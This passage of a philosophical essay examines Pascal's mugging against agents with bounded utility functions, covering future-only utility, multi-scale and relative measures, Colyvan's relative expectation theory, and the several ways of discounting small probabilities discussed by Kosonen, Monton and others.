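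An exponential function avoids the reversal in the table, because ten known years scale down every difference by the same factor, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about the mugger. The exponential agent described earlier has a record of 10,000 good years and a credence of 10^-22 that its past was short and that paying the mugger will work. If it counts only the future, it refuses, because a day is worth 1/36,500 of the best possible offer, far more than a 10^-22 chance of that offer. If it had foreseen this meeting at the start of its life, with the same credences, all those years would still have been ahead of it and would have counted. An extra year would then have mattered about 10^43 times as much after a short life as after a long one. The younger self would therefore want the older one to pay, and would leave binding instructions to do so if it could.

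So the agent keeps its five dollars by going against what it once wanted, and it is hard to say whether its earlier or later preferences should prevail. Most people do care more about future pain than past pain. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011), the philosopher Tom Dougherty showed that this preference can lead people who also dislike risk to make choices that are certain to leave them worse off. In an example like his, a patient has an equal chance of two courses of treatment. The first involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the second involves no pain on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A drug will erase all memory of Tuesday, so on Wednesday the patient still won't know which course it is. On Monday the first course looks worse, by five hours to three, so a cautious patient takes a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the first course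 and lengthens it by 30 on the second. On Wednesday only Thursday's pain remains, so the second course looks worse, and the patient takes a pill that shortens the pain by 29 minutes on the second course and lengthens it by 30 on the first. Together, the pills add a minute of pain on either course.

An agent whose bounded utility function counts only the future is risk-averse because the function is curved, so it is open to the same treatment. Using an exponential curve doesn't help, because the patient's past suffering is linked to their future suffering.

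Altruists may find the future-only function harder to accept than egoists do, because it frees them from having to study ancient Egypt only by giving no value to the happiness of the dead. The person who asked the later question on LessWrong considered counting only the good that an agent itself brings about, but wanted to value people's happiness whoever had caused it. Under this narrower count, in the earlier choice between a sure 10 units of welfare and an even chance of 60, a newcomer to charity would take the sure 10, while a colleague who had already brought about 100 units would take the chance of 60. They would disagree about which programme to fund, although they care about the same strangers. A mugger can also dispute how much good an agent has done, just as he can dispute how good its past years were.

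### Spreading utility over many scales

Another commenter, Carl, still counted the whole life but tried to stop the agent from getting so close to the upper bound on utility. His function gives some weight to each of a long list of achievements, starting with a happy human lifespan, then thousands of years of life, then billions, then the sort of existence open to a mind the size of Jupiter. After that come lifespans on the scale of the number of atoms in the universe, then lifespans on the scale of the gigantic finite numbers that mathematicians have defined, and finally endless life.

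There is also a reason to want this change apart from the mugger. In another discussion on LessWrong, someone tested the function 1 − 1/n², where n is the number of people living good lives. Ten good lives for certain are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with a 10% chance of none, is worth about 0.9. The agent therefore prefers the ten people, a choice few would defend. If that function instead supplies half of the total utility, and the other half comes from a second term that gets near its maximum only for vast populations, the ten people are worth about 0.495 and the gamble is still worth about 0.9, so the agent gambles. The critic expected the problem to persist to some extent, and it does, because an agent whose population already brings both terms near their maximum still won't risk any of it for a larger one.

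Spreading utility out in this way slows the approach to the ceiling. We can see how much that helps by comparing the function used earlier, 100 − 100/n, with 100 − 100/log n, using base-10 logarithms and n of at least 10. A mugger can put 19 utils at stake with either function. With the second, for example, he could tell the agent that it has had only 10,000 units of good and offer to bring it up to 10^17. We assume that the agent's credence that paying him works is 10^-20 at every age, and that he would be credible enough if the record were false.

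| | 100 − 100/n | 100 − 100/log n |
|---|---|---|
| Room left after a googol units | 10^-98 utils | 1 util |
| Agent pays even if five dollars buy all the room left | after 5 × 10^20 units | after 10^(5 × 10^20) units |
| Agent pays if five dollars buy one more unit | after 2 × 10^10 units | after 7 × 10^17 units |

The slower function is an enormous improvement in terms of the room left below the bound. An agent that already has a googol units can still gain a whole util, and the second row shows that its room runs low vastly later. The improvement in the last row is much smaller. The agent holds out about thirty million times as long, but it still pays the mugger long before it reaches a googol units.

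No curve can do much better than that if five dollars buy a fixed amount of good and each further unit of good is worth no more than the one before. After an agent has had n units, the next one is worth at most 100/n utils, because each of those n units is worth at least as much as the next one and together they are worth at most 100 utils. With 19 utils at stake and a credence of 10^-20, every such agent pays by the time it has had about 5 × 10^20 units.

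The slower curve also helps an ordinary mugger, who does not change the record. After a googol units, he can offer up to 1 util, while one more unit is worth about 4 × 10^-103 utils. The break-even credence is therefore about 4 × 10^-103, compared with 10^-100 on the faster curve.

Five dollars are worth more to the agent if they can buy a chance at a much larger total. With the logarithmic function, squaring the total halves the gap between the agent's utility and the bound. If an agent with a googol units can use five dollars to buy a one in 10^15 chance of squaring its total, the five dollars are worth 5 × 10^-16 utils, which is enough for the agent to turn the mugger down. This approach also fails once the total passes about 10^260,000 units.

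A commenter on Fallenstein's post argued against Carl that no bounded function can keep giving significant weight to additional years forever, so the mugger only has to wait until the agent's utility is within epsilon of 100. Fallenstein agreed that this had been the idea of the post.

Carl's list has one item, endless life, that an agent can't have achieved at any finite age. If endless life carries 10 utils, the agent always has at least 10 utils left to gain. Carl thought it reasonable to give endless life special weight. Once a mind had run through all its possible states, it would have to repeat itself or grow. He didn't much prefer blissfully repeating himself at the size of a galaxy to doing so at the size of a planet, but he could care about not coming to an end.

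The agent can then refuse the mugger at any age, if it believes that five dollars would raise its chances of living for ever by enough. If the increase is one in 10^15, the five dollars are worth 10^-14 utils, far more than the mugger's offer at a credence of 10^-20. If the increase is less than about one in 5 × 10^19, the mugger's offer is worth more. Fallenstein's post opens with a joke about an agent with unbounded utility that escapes its mugger by thinking up an even better harebrained scheme for spending five dollars. Carl's agent, in extreme old age, is in a similar position. It has to find a long shot that is better than the mugger's, and it will devote its resources to that long shot whether or not a mugger appears, which is what worried Fallenstein.

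### Measuring good against what was possible

Carl added some relative measures to his list, such as living for a given fraction of the years that the laws of physics allowed, or living as long as a given proportion of one's own generation. A drawback of the second measure is that an agent can improve its standing by making its contemporaries die young. Another commenter proposed using only a relative measure, in which the value of a universe would be an average over every place in it where somebody might be having an experience, whether or not anybody is.

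Suppose an agent with this utility function has lived 4↑↑↑↑4 good years and then learns that the universe has room for TREE(100). Its life so far becomes a negligible share of what is possible, so almost the whole utility scale is ahead of it again. The mugger's offer of a googol years also shrinks if the universe outside the simulation is similarly large. Spending five dollars on survival keeps its value, as it does with a future-only function, and the agent's plans stay consistent because the past still counts in proportion to its size.

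Fallenstein objected that physics might let the agent influence how large the universe is. The agent might then choose a small universe because it had a better chance of filling it with people having fun. When someone asked what was wrong with that, Fallenstein compared a universe of size googolplex, in which 10^15 people lead interesting, fulfilling and diverse lives, with a universe of size googol that has 10^12 such people. Fallenstein thinks the first is better, since it contains a thousand times as many good lives. But the smaller universe is 10^-88 full, and the larger one is emptier by a factor with nearly a googol digits, so the relative measure ranks the smaller one far higher.

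One could answer by dividing by what the agent could have attained instead of by the size of the universe it ends up with. If the agent could have created either universe, both totals are divided by the same number, and the agent prefers the universe with 10^15 people. This solves the problem for universes the agent chooses between, but not for its uncertainty about which universe it lives in. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 lives could be saved and that a million could. The agent can fund either a programme that saves 50 people if the lower number is right, or one that saves 5,000 if the higher number is right. It funds the first, because that programme has an even chance of achieving half of what was possible, while the second has an even chance of achieving half a percent.

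Any fixed amount of good is a larger share of a small universe than of a large one, so an agent that is unsure of the size will make many of its choices as if the universe were small. A mugger can exploit this. He says that the real universe, outside the simulation, has room for only a googol years, and that he will let the agent have nearly all of them for five dollars. He no longer needs to dispute the record itself. If he is right, almost 100 utils are at stake. If the universe instead has room for TREE(100) years and five dollars buy one of them, the money is worth only 100 divided by TREE(100) utils. The agent is this vulnerable from the day it learns how large the universe is, even if it hasn't lived long. It can have reason to refuse only if the money could buy something whose value grows with the universe, such as a slightly better chance of surviving to enjoy it.

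Averages are also weak against the ordinary mugger. Suppose N beings exist whatever the agent does, with an average welfare of 0. Adding n people with a welfare of 1 brings the average to n/(n + N), which is the function from the table with N in place of 10. It has a ceiling of 1, but it is nearly linear while n is much smaller than N. If N is 10, one life for certain is worth vastly more than a one in 10^15 chance of 10^17 lives. If N is 10^18, the gamble is worth about 90 times as much as the certain life.

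Populations of that size are plausible. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that at any recent time the Earth has been home to trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals, and that the observable universe is probably a small part of the whole. They show that when enough beings exist independently of our choices, ranking outcomes by average welfare gives nearly the same results as adding up welfare after subtracting some fixed level for each life. In one of their examples, everyone has a welfare of 1, and the choice is between raising them all to 2 and adding new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, raising everyone to 2 gives the higher average, however many people could be added. But with a large enough background population at a welfare of 0, adding people gives the higher average once the newcomers number more than two-thirds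 of the original people. So in a large world, an average can have an upper bound that doesn't affect choices at the stakes an ordinary mugger needs.

### Comparing differences between options

The person who asked the later LessWrong question hoped instead to leave the utility function alone and subtract whatever the options have in common. If the welfare of the ancient Egyptians is the same whichever option the agent takes, it should be subtracted before the agent calculates how close its utility is to the ceiling, and so should a long-lived agent's past. The idea came from relative expectation theory, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008.

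Colyvan's theory compares two options state by state. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the possible states of the world, a₁, a₂ and so on the utilities of option A in those states, and b₁, b₂ and so on those of option B. The agent should prefer A to B when

p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0.

Colyvan devised this theory for games like the St Petersburg game. Suppose a second game, played on the same coin tosses, pays one util more than the first in every case. It is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so the usual theory can't rank them. The differences in payoff are all 1, so their probability-weighted sum is 1, and Colyvan's theory ranks the second game higher.

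When the expected utilities are finite, however, the two theories always agree. One can split the sum of the differences into two sums:

p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + … = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) − (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) = EU(A) − EU(B).

The left-hand side is positive exactly when A has the higher expected utility. Splitting an infinite sum like this can go wrong if the resulting sums don't converge, but with a bounded utility function they always do. An agent with such a function can therefore adopt Colyvan's theory without changing any of its choices.

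In the mugging, the difference in utility between paying and refusing is 19 utils in the state where the record is false and payment works, and −c in the state where the record is true. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the condition the argument started from: the agent pays if p × 19 is greater than c. The past doesn't cancel, because the agent applies its bounded function to each whole life before subtracting, and so subtracts utilities rather than years. The difference is u(b + x) − u(b), where b is the number of good years in the past and x the number to come, and it shrinks as b grows.

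The person who had raised the idea saw this during the discussion and realised they had been imagining the steps in the opposite order, first subtracting the amounts of good and then applying a bounded function to the difference. That order would remove the past from the calculation, but it would also give up transitivity, their other concern.

Suppose the agent values a difference of d years at d/(10 + |d|), and someone sells tickets that all depend on a single draw. With each ticket, the agent has a one in ten chance of gaining two years and otherwise loses a tenth of a year. Buying one more ticket is worth 0.1 × 0.167 − 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, however many the agent already holds, because only the difference counts. So it buys ten. Compared with having no tickets, it now has a one in ten chance of gaining 20 years and otherwise loses one year, which is worth 0.1 × 0.667 − 0.9 × 0.091,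 or about −0.015. The agent therefore prefers no tickets to ten and would pay to give them all back, and then be ready to buy the first one again.

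## Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent can also keep its credences and utility function but change how it combines them. The usual proposal is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. The agent still believes that the mugger might be honest, but doesn't let that belief affect its actions. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this three centuries ago as an answer to the St Petersburg game. Kosonen reports that, among recent defenders, Bradley Monton thinks rationality requires ignoring very small probabilities, while Nicholas Smith thinks ignoring them is rationally permissible.

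Anyone who ignores very small probabilities needs a threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, and reasonable people don't worry about it. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, on similar grounds. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, though he thinks people can reasonably differ.

### What happens when the mugger calls

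In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and maximises expected utility.

The earlier agent has 10^-30 utils of room, a doubt of 10^-18 about its record and a credence of 10^-20 in the mugger's whole claim. If it pays, it has a 10^-18 chance of ending up as a swindled billion-year-old with 80 utils and a 10^-20 chance of getting 99. Under Monton's threshold, it ignores both outcomes and considers only the loss of whatever five dollars would buy, so it refuses to pay.

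But a doubt of 10^-18 is remarkably small. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay that looks for a principled threshold, drew a comment with a rule of thumb about this. Of the ten billion or so people alive, at least one is presumably having experiences that have nothing to do with reality, and nobody can tell that they aren't that person. On this view nobody should trust their senses beyond one part in ten billion. So suppose the agent's doubt is 10^-10, and that it gives the mugger a one in a hundred million chance of delivering if the record is false. The mugger's whole claim then has a probability of 10^-18, far below Monton's threshold, while the doubt about the record is 200,000 times above it. An ordinary expected utility maximiser pays in this case too, and the versions of the threshold rule disagree:

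| Version | What the agent ignores | Doubt 10^-18, claim 10^-20 | Doubt 10^-10, claim 10^-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Improbable outcomes | Refuses | Pays |
| State | Improbable states of the world | Refuses | Refuses |
| Tail | The best and worst ends of the range of outcomes | Refuses | Pays |
| Absolutist stochastic | Utility levels it is very unlikely to reach | Pays | Pays |
| Baseline stochastic | Very unlikely gains and losses from the status quo | Refuses | Refuses |

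The naive agent's payment is surprising because the prize is the only outcome it ignores. The agent redistributes the prize's 10^-18 probability among the other outcomes, and nearly all of it goes to the life in which the record is true, which is worth almost 100 utils. In effect, the agent treats the prize as worth 100 utils instead of 99. It would pay just as readily if the stranger had promised torture, because its calculation doesn't use the value of an ignored outcome.

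Kosonen has a simpler example of the same fault, with a threshold of 3%. Ticket A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. Ticket B is identical except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in one state, which has a probability of 1%. The agent ignores the $100 on both tickets. After scaling up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, it values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, although B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more.

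An agent who uses state discounting does not pay here, because she ignores the same state, in which the record is false and the mugger is honest, when evaluating both options. But Kosonen finds that each way of making state discounting precise leads to cyclic preferences or violates some dominance principle.

Tail discounting is more promising in general. Kosonen takes it from Beckstead and Thomas, who proposed it as a cleaned-up version of Smith's and Monton's view. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts a slice of probability as large as the threshold off each end, and scales up what is left. An ordinary mugger's prize is usually at the very top, so the upper cut removes it. The false-record mugger's prize is in the middle. At 99 utils, it is better than what a swindled billion-year-old gets but worse than the life the agent almost certainly has. The agent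 ignores it only if the lower cut removes every outcome in which the record is false. A slice of 5 × 10^-16 does that when the probability that the record is false is 10^-18. When that probability is 10^-10, the slice removes only one part in 200,000 of it, so the prize counts in full and the agent pays.

Under absolutist stochastic discounting, the agent multiplies each step up in utility by the probability of getting at least that far, and stops when this probability falls below the threshold. The step from 80 utils to 99 has a probability of nearly 1, because a true record takes the agent past that step. So the agent ignores nothing and pays, whatever the threshold. What the agent already has can change its choices in ordinary cases too. In Kosonen's example, an agent with a threshold of 2% chooses between a sure dollar and a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining $10 and a 1% chance of losing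 $1,000. It prefers the gamble if it has no money, but not if it has $2,000 in the bank. For an altruist, the starting point could include the welfare of people in ancient Egypt, so an altruist who followed this rule could have to study their lives before choosing.

Baseline stochastic discounting does better against the mugger because the agent considers only changes from the status quo. If the agent pays, it almost certainly loses a little and has a 10^-18 chance of gaining 19 utils, which it ignores. But Kosonen notes that an agent that ignores its background in this way must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

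### How the agent groups its outcomes

Even an agent that uses the baseline version has to decide which probabilities to compare with the threshold. It could separately check the probability that the record is false (10^-10) and the probability that the mugger is honest if the record is false (10^-8). Both are above the threshold, so the agent pays. If it multiplies the two probabilities first, it gets 10^-18, which is below the threshold, and refuses. The versions in the table all require multiplying first, but the general idea of ignoring tiny probabilities is compatible with either procedure.

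Whether it is reasonable to ignore a small probability may also depend on what kind of probability it is. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes ignoring low objective chances, such as a lottery's, from ignoring low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. In the mugging, the agent's record is already either true or false, so a defence that covered only objective chances wouldn't apply.

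How outcomes are grouped also causes problems in cases without a mugger. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some very large N. The player can lose at most a dollar, so the game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each prize falls below the threshold. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines a diet that raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time ignores them all, even though the chance of getting at least one is high.

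Tail discounting handles both examples because it uses the chance of an outcome at least this good or at least this bad. It doesn't help when small probabilities are spread over many choices. Yoaav Isaacs, who argued in 2016 that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected, raised a problem about choices made over time. Smith and Monton answered that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. For example, a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt should consider all the journeys of a lifetime.

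This answer makes the agent vulnerable to mugging again. Suppose a thousand strangers make the same offer and, if the record is false, each has an independent one in a hundred million chance of being honest. Under the baseline version, the agent refuses each offer individually. Together, the offers give it a 10^-15 chance of a googol years, which is twice Monton's threshold. That chance is worth 1.9 × 10^-14 utils, and the thousand payments cost only about 10^-16, so the agent should pay all the strangers.

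*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* lets an agent ignore a probability if it expects the event to happen less than once over all the deals of that kind it could make in its life. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10^-21 chance of success every second for 60 years would make 1.9 billion deals and would almost certainly never win. An agent that expects to live another 4↑↑↑↑4 years could make so many deals that it could ignore hardly any probabilities. But repetition is a poor reason for this agent to pay the false-record mugger, because it has only one past, and if its record is true, every payment is wasted.

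### Paying to avoid a later choice

Kosonen's main objection is that people who ignore small probabilities will pay for things they could have had for free. Suppose an agent uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2%. It has a 98% chance of getting a dollar and a 2% chance of facing a coin toss, in which it wins a dollar or loses a million. The loss has an overall probability of 1%, so the agent ignores it and prefers this gamble to one that replaces the toss with a payoff of zero. But if it reaches the toss, the loss will have a probability of 50%, and the agent will want to swap the toss for a payoff of zero. Because it foresees this and now dislikes the swap, it pays a small sum to rule the swap out, though it could have declined the swap later for free.

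The false-record mugger can set up something similar. Suppose that a reliable test tomorrow will show the agent whether its record is false, and that the mugger will then ask for his five dollars. If the agent learns that the record is false, the chance that he will deliver is one in a hundred million, well above the threshold, and it will pay. Today the probability that the record is false and he will deliver is only 10^-18. An agent using the baseline version ignores that possibility, so it counts tomorrow's payment as an expected loss of 10^-19 utils. Paying four dollars today has an expected loss of about 8 × 10^-20 utils, which is smaller, so the agent will give the mugger four dollars now if he promises not to ask for five tomorrow.

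Kosonen argues that evaluating similar choices together does not prevent this kind of exploitation. The agent could instead be resolute, which means making a plan and keeping to it. It would decide today to refuse tomorrow, whatever the test shows, and save its four dollars. Kosonen objects that a resolute agent in the original example must go through with a coin toss that could lose it a million dollars, even when it could walk away without losing anything. The example works with any larger loss too. Resoluteness looks less foolish against the mugger, since it only means giving up a one in a hundred million chance of a longer life. But an agent that uses this rule for all its decisions will face both kinds of case.

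Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to cyclic preferences or to verdicts much like those of fanaticism, even if the threshold varies with the context.

### What is left for the ceiling to do

If a threshold worked, the agent would have less need of a bounded utility function. Bostrom's Pascal gives his mugger a credence of 10^-16, a fifth of Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, so he could keep his wallet even with unbounded utility. The threshold also stops de Blanc's sums from diverging, because at most 2 quadrillion different outcomes can each have a probability that high, and a naive agent therefore adds up finitely many terms. Without a bound, five dollars need not lose their value as the good years accumulate, which removes the weakness that the false-record mugger exploits.

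However, the threshold gives no protection against probabilities above it. Kosonen points out that if utility is unbounded and the threshold is just below one in 2 quadrillion, any sure good is worse than a one in 2 quadrillion chance of some greater one. In the Lifespan Dilemma, an agent with this threshold and no ceiling on utility would accept about 35 million swaps before stopping, and would then almost certainly die within the hour. A ceiling would make the agent stop sooner.

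Bounding utility also limits the damage that a sharp probability threshold can do. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagined a person who lives for 80 years and ignores any event expected less than once in that time. If a near-infinite disaster happens every 79.99 years on average, preventing it should take over the person's life, but if it happens every 80.01 years, they should ignore it. Another commenter considered fading the probabilities out gradually, but realized that this would only move the jump, perhaps to once in 8,000 years, and concluded that something like bounded utility was necessary.

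With a ceiling of 100, a floor of 0 and Monton's threshold, an outcome at the threshold can change expected utility by at most 5 × 10^-14 utils. That is trivial to a billion-year-old, for whom five dollars are worth 10^-9 utils, but it is far more than everything else at stake for the agent with 10^-30 utils of room. Under the baseline version, this agent pays a false-record mugger whose claim has a probability of 10^-15 and refuses one whose claim has a probability of 10^-16, although paying has much the higher expected utility in both cases.

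Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that agents who ignore states below a probability threshold become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between the risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. They also won't bet on an ignored state, however good the odds. Others can make money from such agents, as in the Inverse Lottery, which a commenter on the essay proposed. Each of 10,000 ticket holders receives a dollar, except for one, who must pay $20,000. People who ignore one-in-10,000 chances will all take a ticket, and the organiser makes $10,001.

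### A threshold based on the agent's reliability

Buffon's and Monton's thresholds look arbitrary. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, an unrefereed preprint on the design of AI agents, Razdan proposes a threshold based on the agent's own reliability. The agent estimates the probability that its reasoning is systematically defective or that it has fundamentally misperceived its situation, whether through faulty hardware, hallucination or malicious deception. The agent then disregards any hypothesis less probable than that. Razdan compares this threshold to the limit of a microscope, beyond which finer detail is unusable.

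This threshold suits the false-record mugging surprisingly well. A forged record is one kind of deception, so the probability of some such failure is at least as high as the doubt about the record. The mugger's claim requires the record to be false, so it can't be more probable than that doubt, and its probability never exceeds the threshold, however plausible he is. Tail discounting works too, because the slice it removes from the lower end is now at least as large as the doubt and includes every outcome in which the record is false.

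The mugger can still do harm by making the agent doubt its own reliability. If his story raises the agent's doubt about the record to one in a thousand, the threshold must rise with it, and the agent will start to ignore real dangers with a probability of one in two thousand. Someone could make the agent neglect its smoke alarm just by making it distrust its memory. If the doubt rises above one half, the two slices that tail discounting removes cover every outcome, leaving the agent nothing to compare.

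The agent could fix the threshold in advance, say at 10^-10. But if the mugger then raises the probability of the prize to 10^-6, tail discounting no longer excludes the prize, and the agent pays. Evidence can sometimes lift a hypothesis above the threshold, although Razdan argues that it can't, because cognitive failure was more probable to begin with and can explain the same observations. Before anyone looks at a shuffled pack of cards, each order has a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67, yet one look through the pack can make a particular order nearly certain. A confused person might have seen any of the other orders, so confusion explains the observation much less well than the pack actually being in that order.

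It is also doubtful that a false record belongs among the failures that set the threshold. When the commenter with the one in ten billion rule applied it to undetectable insanity, someone replied that the case should be set aside because nobody can predict which choices would be good if they were insane and unable to tell, not because it is improbable. That reason would still hold if insanity became more likely. It doesn't apply to the agent with a false record, which has wrong memories but can reason perfectly well and knows what a billion-year-old should think of the mugger's offer. If only failures of reasoning count, and they have a probability of 10^-15, a doubt of 10^-10 about the record is above the threshold again.

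Razdan suggests that a group of agents could safely use a lower threshold, since a majority is unlikely to fail at once. If each of three agents has an independent 10^-10 chance of failure, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 10^-20. But whoever forged one agent's record could have forged all three, so the chance that their records are false may still be 10^-10. With the lower threshold, the group no longer ignores the mugger's claim, which has a probability of 10^-18, and votes to pay him.

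## Accepting that the agent should pay

Perhaps the agent should pay. If its record is true, it loses almost nothing it values, and if the record is false, it may gain 19 utils. On this view the agent is making no mistake, and paying looks foolish only to people who have lived a few decades and to whom five dollars still matters.

### What all the payments cost together

An agent that pays one mugger will probably meet more. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects to giving in to Pascal's mugger because anyone could then take free money from the agent, and it recommends a bounded utility function to prevent this. Kosonen is more cautious, arguing that an agent with a bounded function won't give an ordinary mugger everything it owns for a single offer, but may lose everything if the mugger keeps coming back.

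The old agent may also lose every dollar it has, but its losses in utils have a limit. If its record is true, one payment can cost it no more than r, the room left. The same limit holds for any number of payments together, because the agent still has the life behind it after all of them. If successive payments cost c₁, c₂ and so on, then

c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ r.

If the agent's utility can fall by at most 10^-30 utils, then that is the most it can lose by paying a thousand muggers, or even 4↑↑↑↑4 of them. At a credence of 10^-20, a single offer is worth far more than that.

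This limit depends on a scale like Fallenstein's, where later suffering can't cancel past good, and it holds only if the record is true. If the record is false, a billion-year-old loses 10^-9 utils with each payment, and enough frauds could do real damage. The agent should therefore stop paying when a billion-year-old would, for instance after meeting so many frauds that it puts the next mugger's chance of delivering below one in nineteen billion.

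In the later LessWrong discussion, the person answering questions saw an immortal's doubts about its past as an ordinary problem of uncertainty, not one caused by bounded utility. Similarly, a householder who insures against fire will almost certainly get nothing for the premium, but pays it because money would matter so much more after a fire. The old agent pays because five dollars' worth of extra life, or a googol years of it, would matter so much more if its life had been short.

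Our feeling that the agent is a fool may not be good evidence either. Another LessWrong commenter suspected that people learn to distrust long shots from the rewards they get in an ordinary lifetime. Saving a thousand lives doesn't feel billions of times better than eating a chocolate bar, so we would learn to pass up gambles that an impartial altruist might accept. We also have no experience of having already had nearly everything we could want.

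### Schemes without a mugger

Fallenstein told the reader who had proposed the loan that an agent consistently maximising expected utility can come up with a harebrained scheme by itself, so the mugger isn't the real problem. The reader agreed that the agent could suppose that some powerful being will reward it with 4↑↑↑↑4 years of fun for making a sacrifice right now.

But the agent can imagine countless beings like that, each with its own price, and the reader wondered why the agent should choose this one. It would do better to look for the cheapest deal, or to invest the five dollars, have six tomorrow and buy a better deal then. An agent with a very long future could keep investing forever without buying anything, so at some point it has to stop waiting. The commenter with the chocolate bar made a similar point about the ordinary mugger, who needs his victim to believe both that enormous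 rewards are possible and that paying him is a likelier way to get one than any other use of the money. No realistic amount of evidence can rule out enormous rewards, but the victim can easily doubt that paying this man is the best way to get one.

So the old agent may be right to pay if it would otherwise spend the money on an ordinary pleasure, but wrong to pay if it could spend it on a more promising long shot, such as looking for signs that it lives in a simulation. Refusing for that reason is hardly reassuring, because an agent that is saving up to contact the simulators has much the same priorities as one that pays the mugger.

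### Escaping instead of living

In a discussion with Carl, the commenter who wanted to spread utility over many scales of achievement, Fallenstein imagined someone with a utility function like Carl's. This person has lived 3↑↑↑3 years in a universe that seems to have room for 2^(3↑↑↑3) years and no more. They would worry more about the tiny probability of getting TREE(100) years than about the years that seem available.

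Fallenstein replied to Carl's list that this was roughly how Fallenstein had been thinking about the problem too, and that the drawbacks of this approach still seemed preferable to those of the alternatives. Fallenstein pointed out one drawback in particular, and Carl agreed. If people reach the higher levels on the list and want their plans to be consistent over time, they will stop living for the future they actually expect. In a universe of size 3↑↑↑3, they will spend almost all their resources trying to break out of a simulation, even without any sign that they are in one, and only a minute fraction on having fun.

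A small calculation shows how such a plan comes about. Suppose an agent has resources for a googol good years. Living n good years is worth 80 − 80/n utils to it, and escaping to a vastly longer life is worth another 10. If it spends everything on escaping, it has a one in 10^15 chance of success, and if it spends half, it has half that chance. Let x be the share it spends on living. It then maximises

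80 − 80/(x × 10^100) + 10 × 10^-15 × (1 − x).

The best x is about 9 × 10^-43, so the agent puts all but about one part in 10^42 of its resources into a project that will almost certainly fail.

Yet that tiny share provides about 9 × 10^57 good years, which is why Fallenstein leaned towards accepting the result. In a universe of size 3↑↑↑3, the minute fraction left over for fun looks, from where we stand, practically as large as 3↑↑↑3 itself. Fallenstein compared this with an artificial intelligence that puts all its resources into looking for physical laws that allow infinite fun, and so almost certainly provides none. An agent that valued years without limit would do the same in the example above. If escape meant 4↑↑↑↑4 years, even one part in 10^42 of its resources would do more good in the escape project than in living, so x would be zero. The ceiling guarantees that the agent lives well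 first, because it values early years so much more than later ones.

But later selves have to keep to the plan. A later self that counted only its own future would set aside another 9 × 10^57 years' worth of resources for itself, and so would the next one. Fallenstein expected people who cared about consistency to design their future selves to keep thinking the bargain a good one. Fallenstein concluded that it may simply be right for immense minds to spend most of their resources guarding against events of infinitesimal probability, but that this is far from obvious.

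### Years or utils

In the example, the agent gives up nearly a googol good years, almost all the years it could have had, for a chance of escaping. It values those years at about 9 × 10^-57 utils and the chance at 10^-14 utils, so the trade is excellent by its own utility function.

Utils are the better measure of the loss if the function really is the agent's own, because they represent which gambles the agent would take. Anyone who calls the loss enormous is applying someone else's preferences. Fallenstein's conclusion applies only to someone who *truly* has a bounded utility function, and people can test whether they do without a mugger. One test is to choose between 9 × 10^57 good years for certain and a googol good years with a one in 10^50 chance of dying tonight instead. Under the function above, the certain years are better, because a one in 10^50 chance of losing 80 utils outweighs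 the 9 × 10^-57 utils that all the extra years would add. If you would take the gamble, that function doesn't describe what you want and shouldn't determine your choices.

The same test gives worse results for altruists. Kosonen, following Beckstead and Thomas, describes a choice between two projects whose success depends on how good humanity's past was. Suppose the utility function is again n/(n + 10), and there is a 95% chance that the past contained 1,000 units of welfare and a 5% chance that it contained only 10. The first project adds 1,000 units, but only if the past was great. The second adds 20 units, but only if the past was poor. The first project's expected gain in utility is 0.0047 and the second's is 0.0125, so the agent prefers a 5% chance of 20 units to a 95% chance of 1,000.

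People's difficulty in thinking about tiny probabilities can't explain this away. The people who would benefit from the larger project don't need help any less because their ancestors were happy, and it is hard to see why an altruist should measure the loss in anything but welfare.

A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* thought that even an egoist would regret having a ceiling on utility. People near their maximum would care less and less about each new thing, until they reached "utility death". This confuses utility with enjoyment, since the old agent may enjoy its breakfast as much as it ever did. But it will give up any number of breakfasts for a slightly better chance of escape, so an observer may find it hard to distinguish from someone who has lost interest in breakfast.

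### The price of having no ceiling

Someone who can't accept any of this could drop the bound on utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues against doing so with a result by the philosopher Vann McGee, who showed how to construct a Dutch book against an agent with unbounded utility. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss.

For example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent can bet on every toss. On the first toss, it loses 1 util if the coin lands heads and wins 2 if it lands tails. On the second, it loses 3 or wins 4, on the third it loses 7 or wins 8, and so on. Every bet favours the agent. But if it takes them all, it ends up 1 util down no matter when the first heads comes. If that happens on the third toss, say, the agent has won 2 and 4 and lost 7. The coin is certain, or as good as certain, to land heads eventually.

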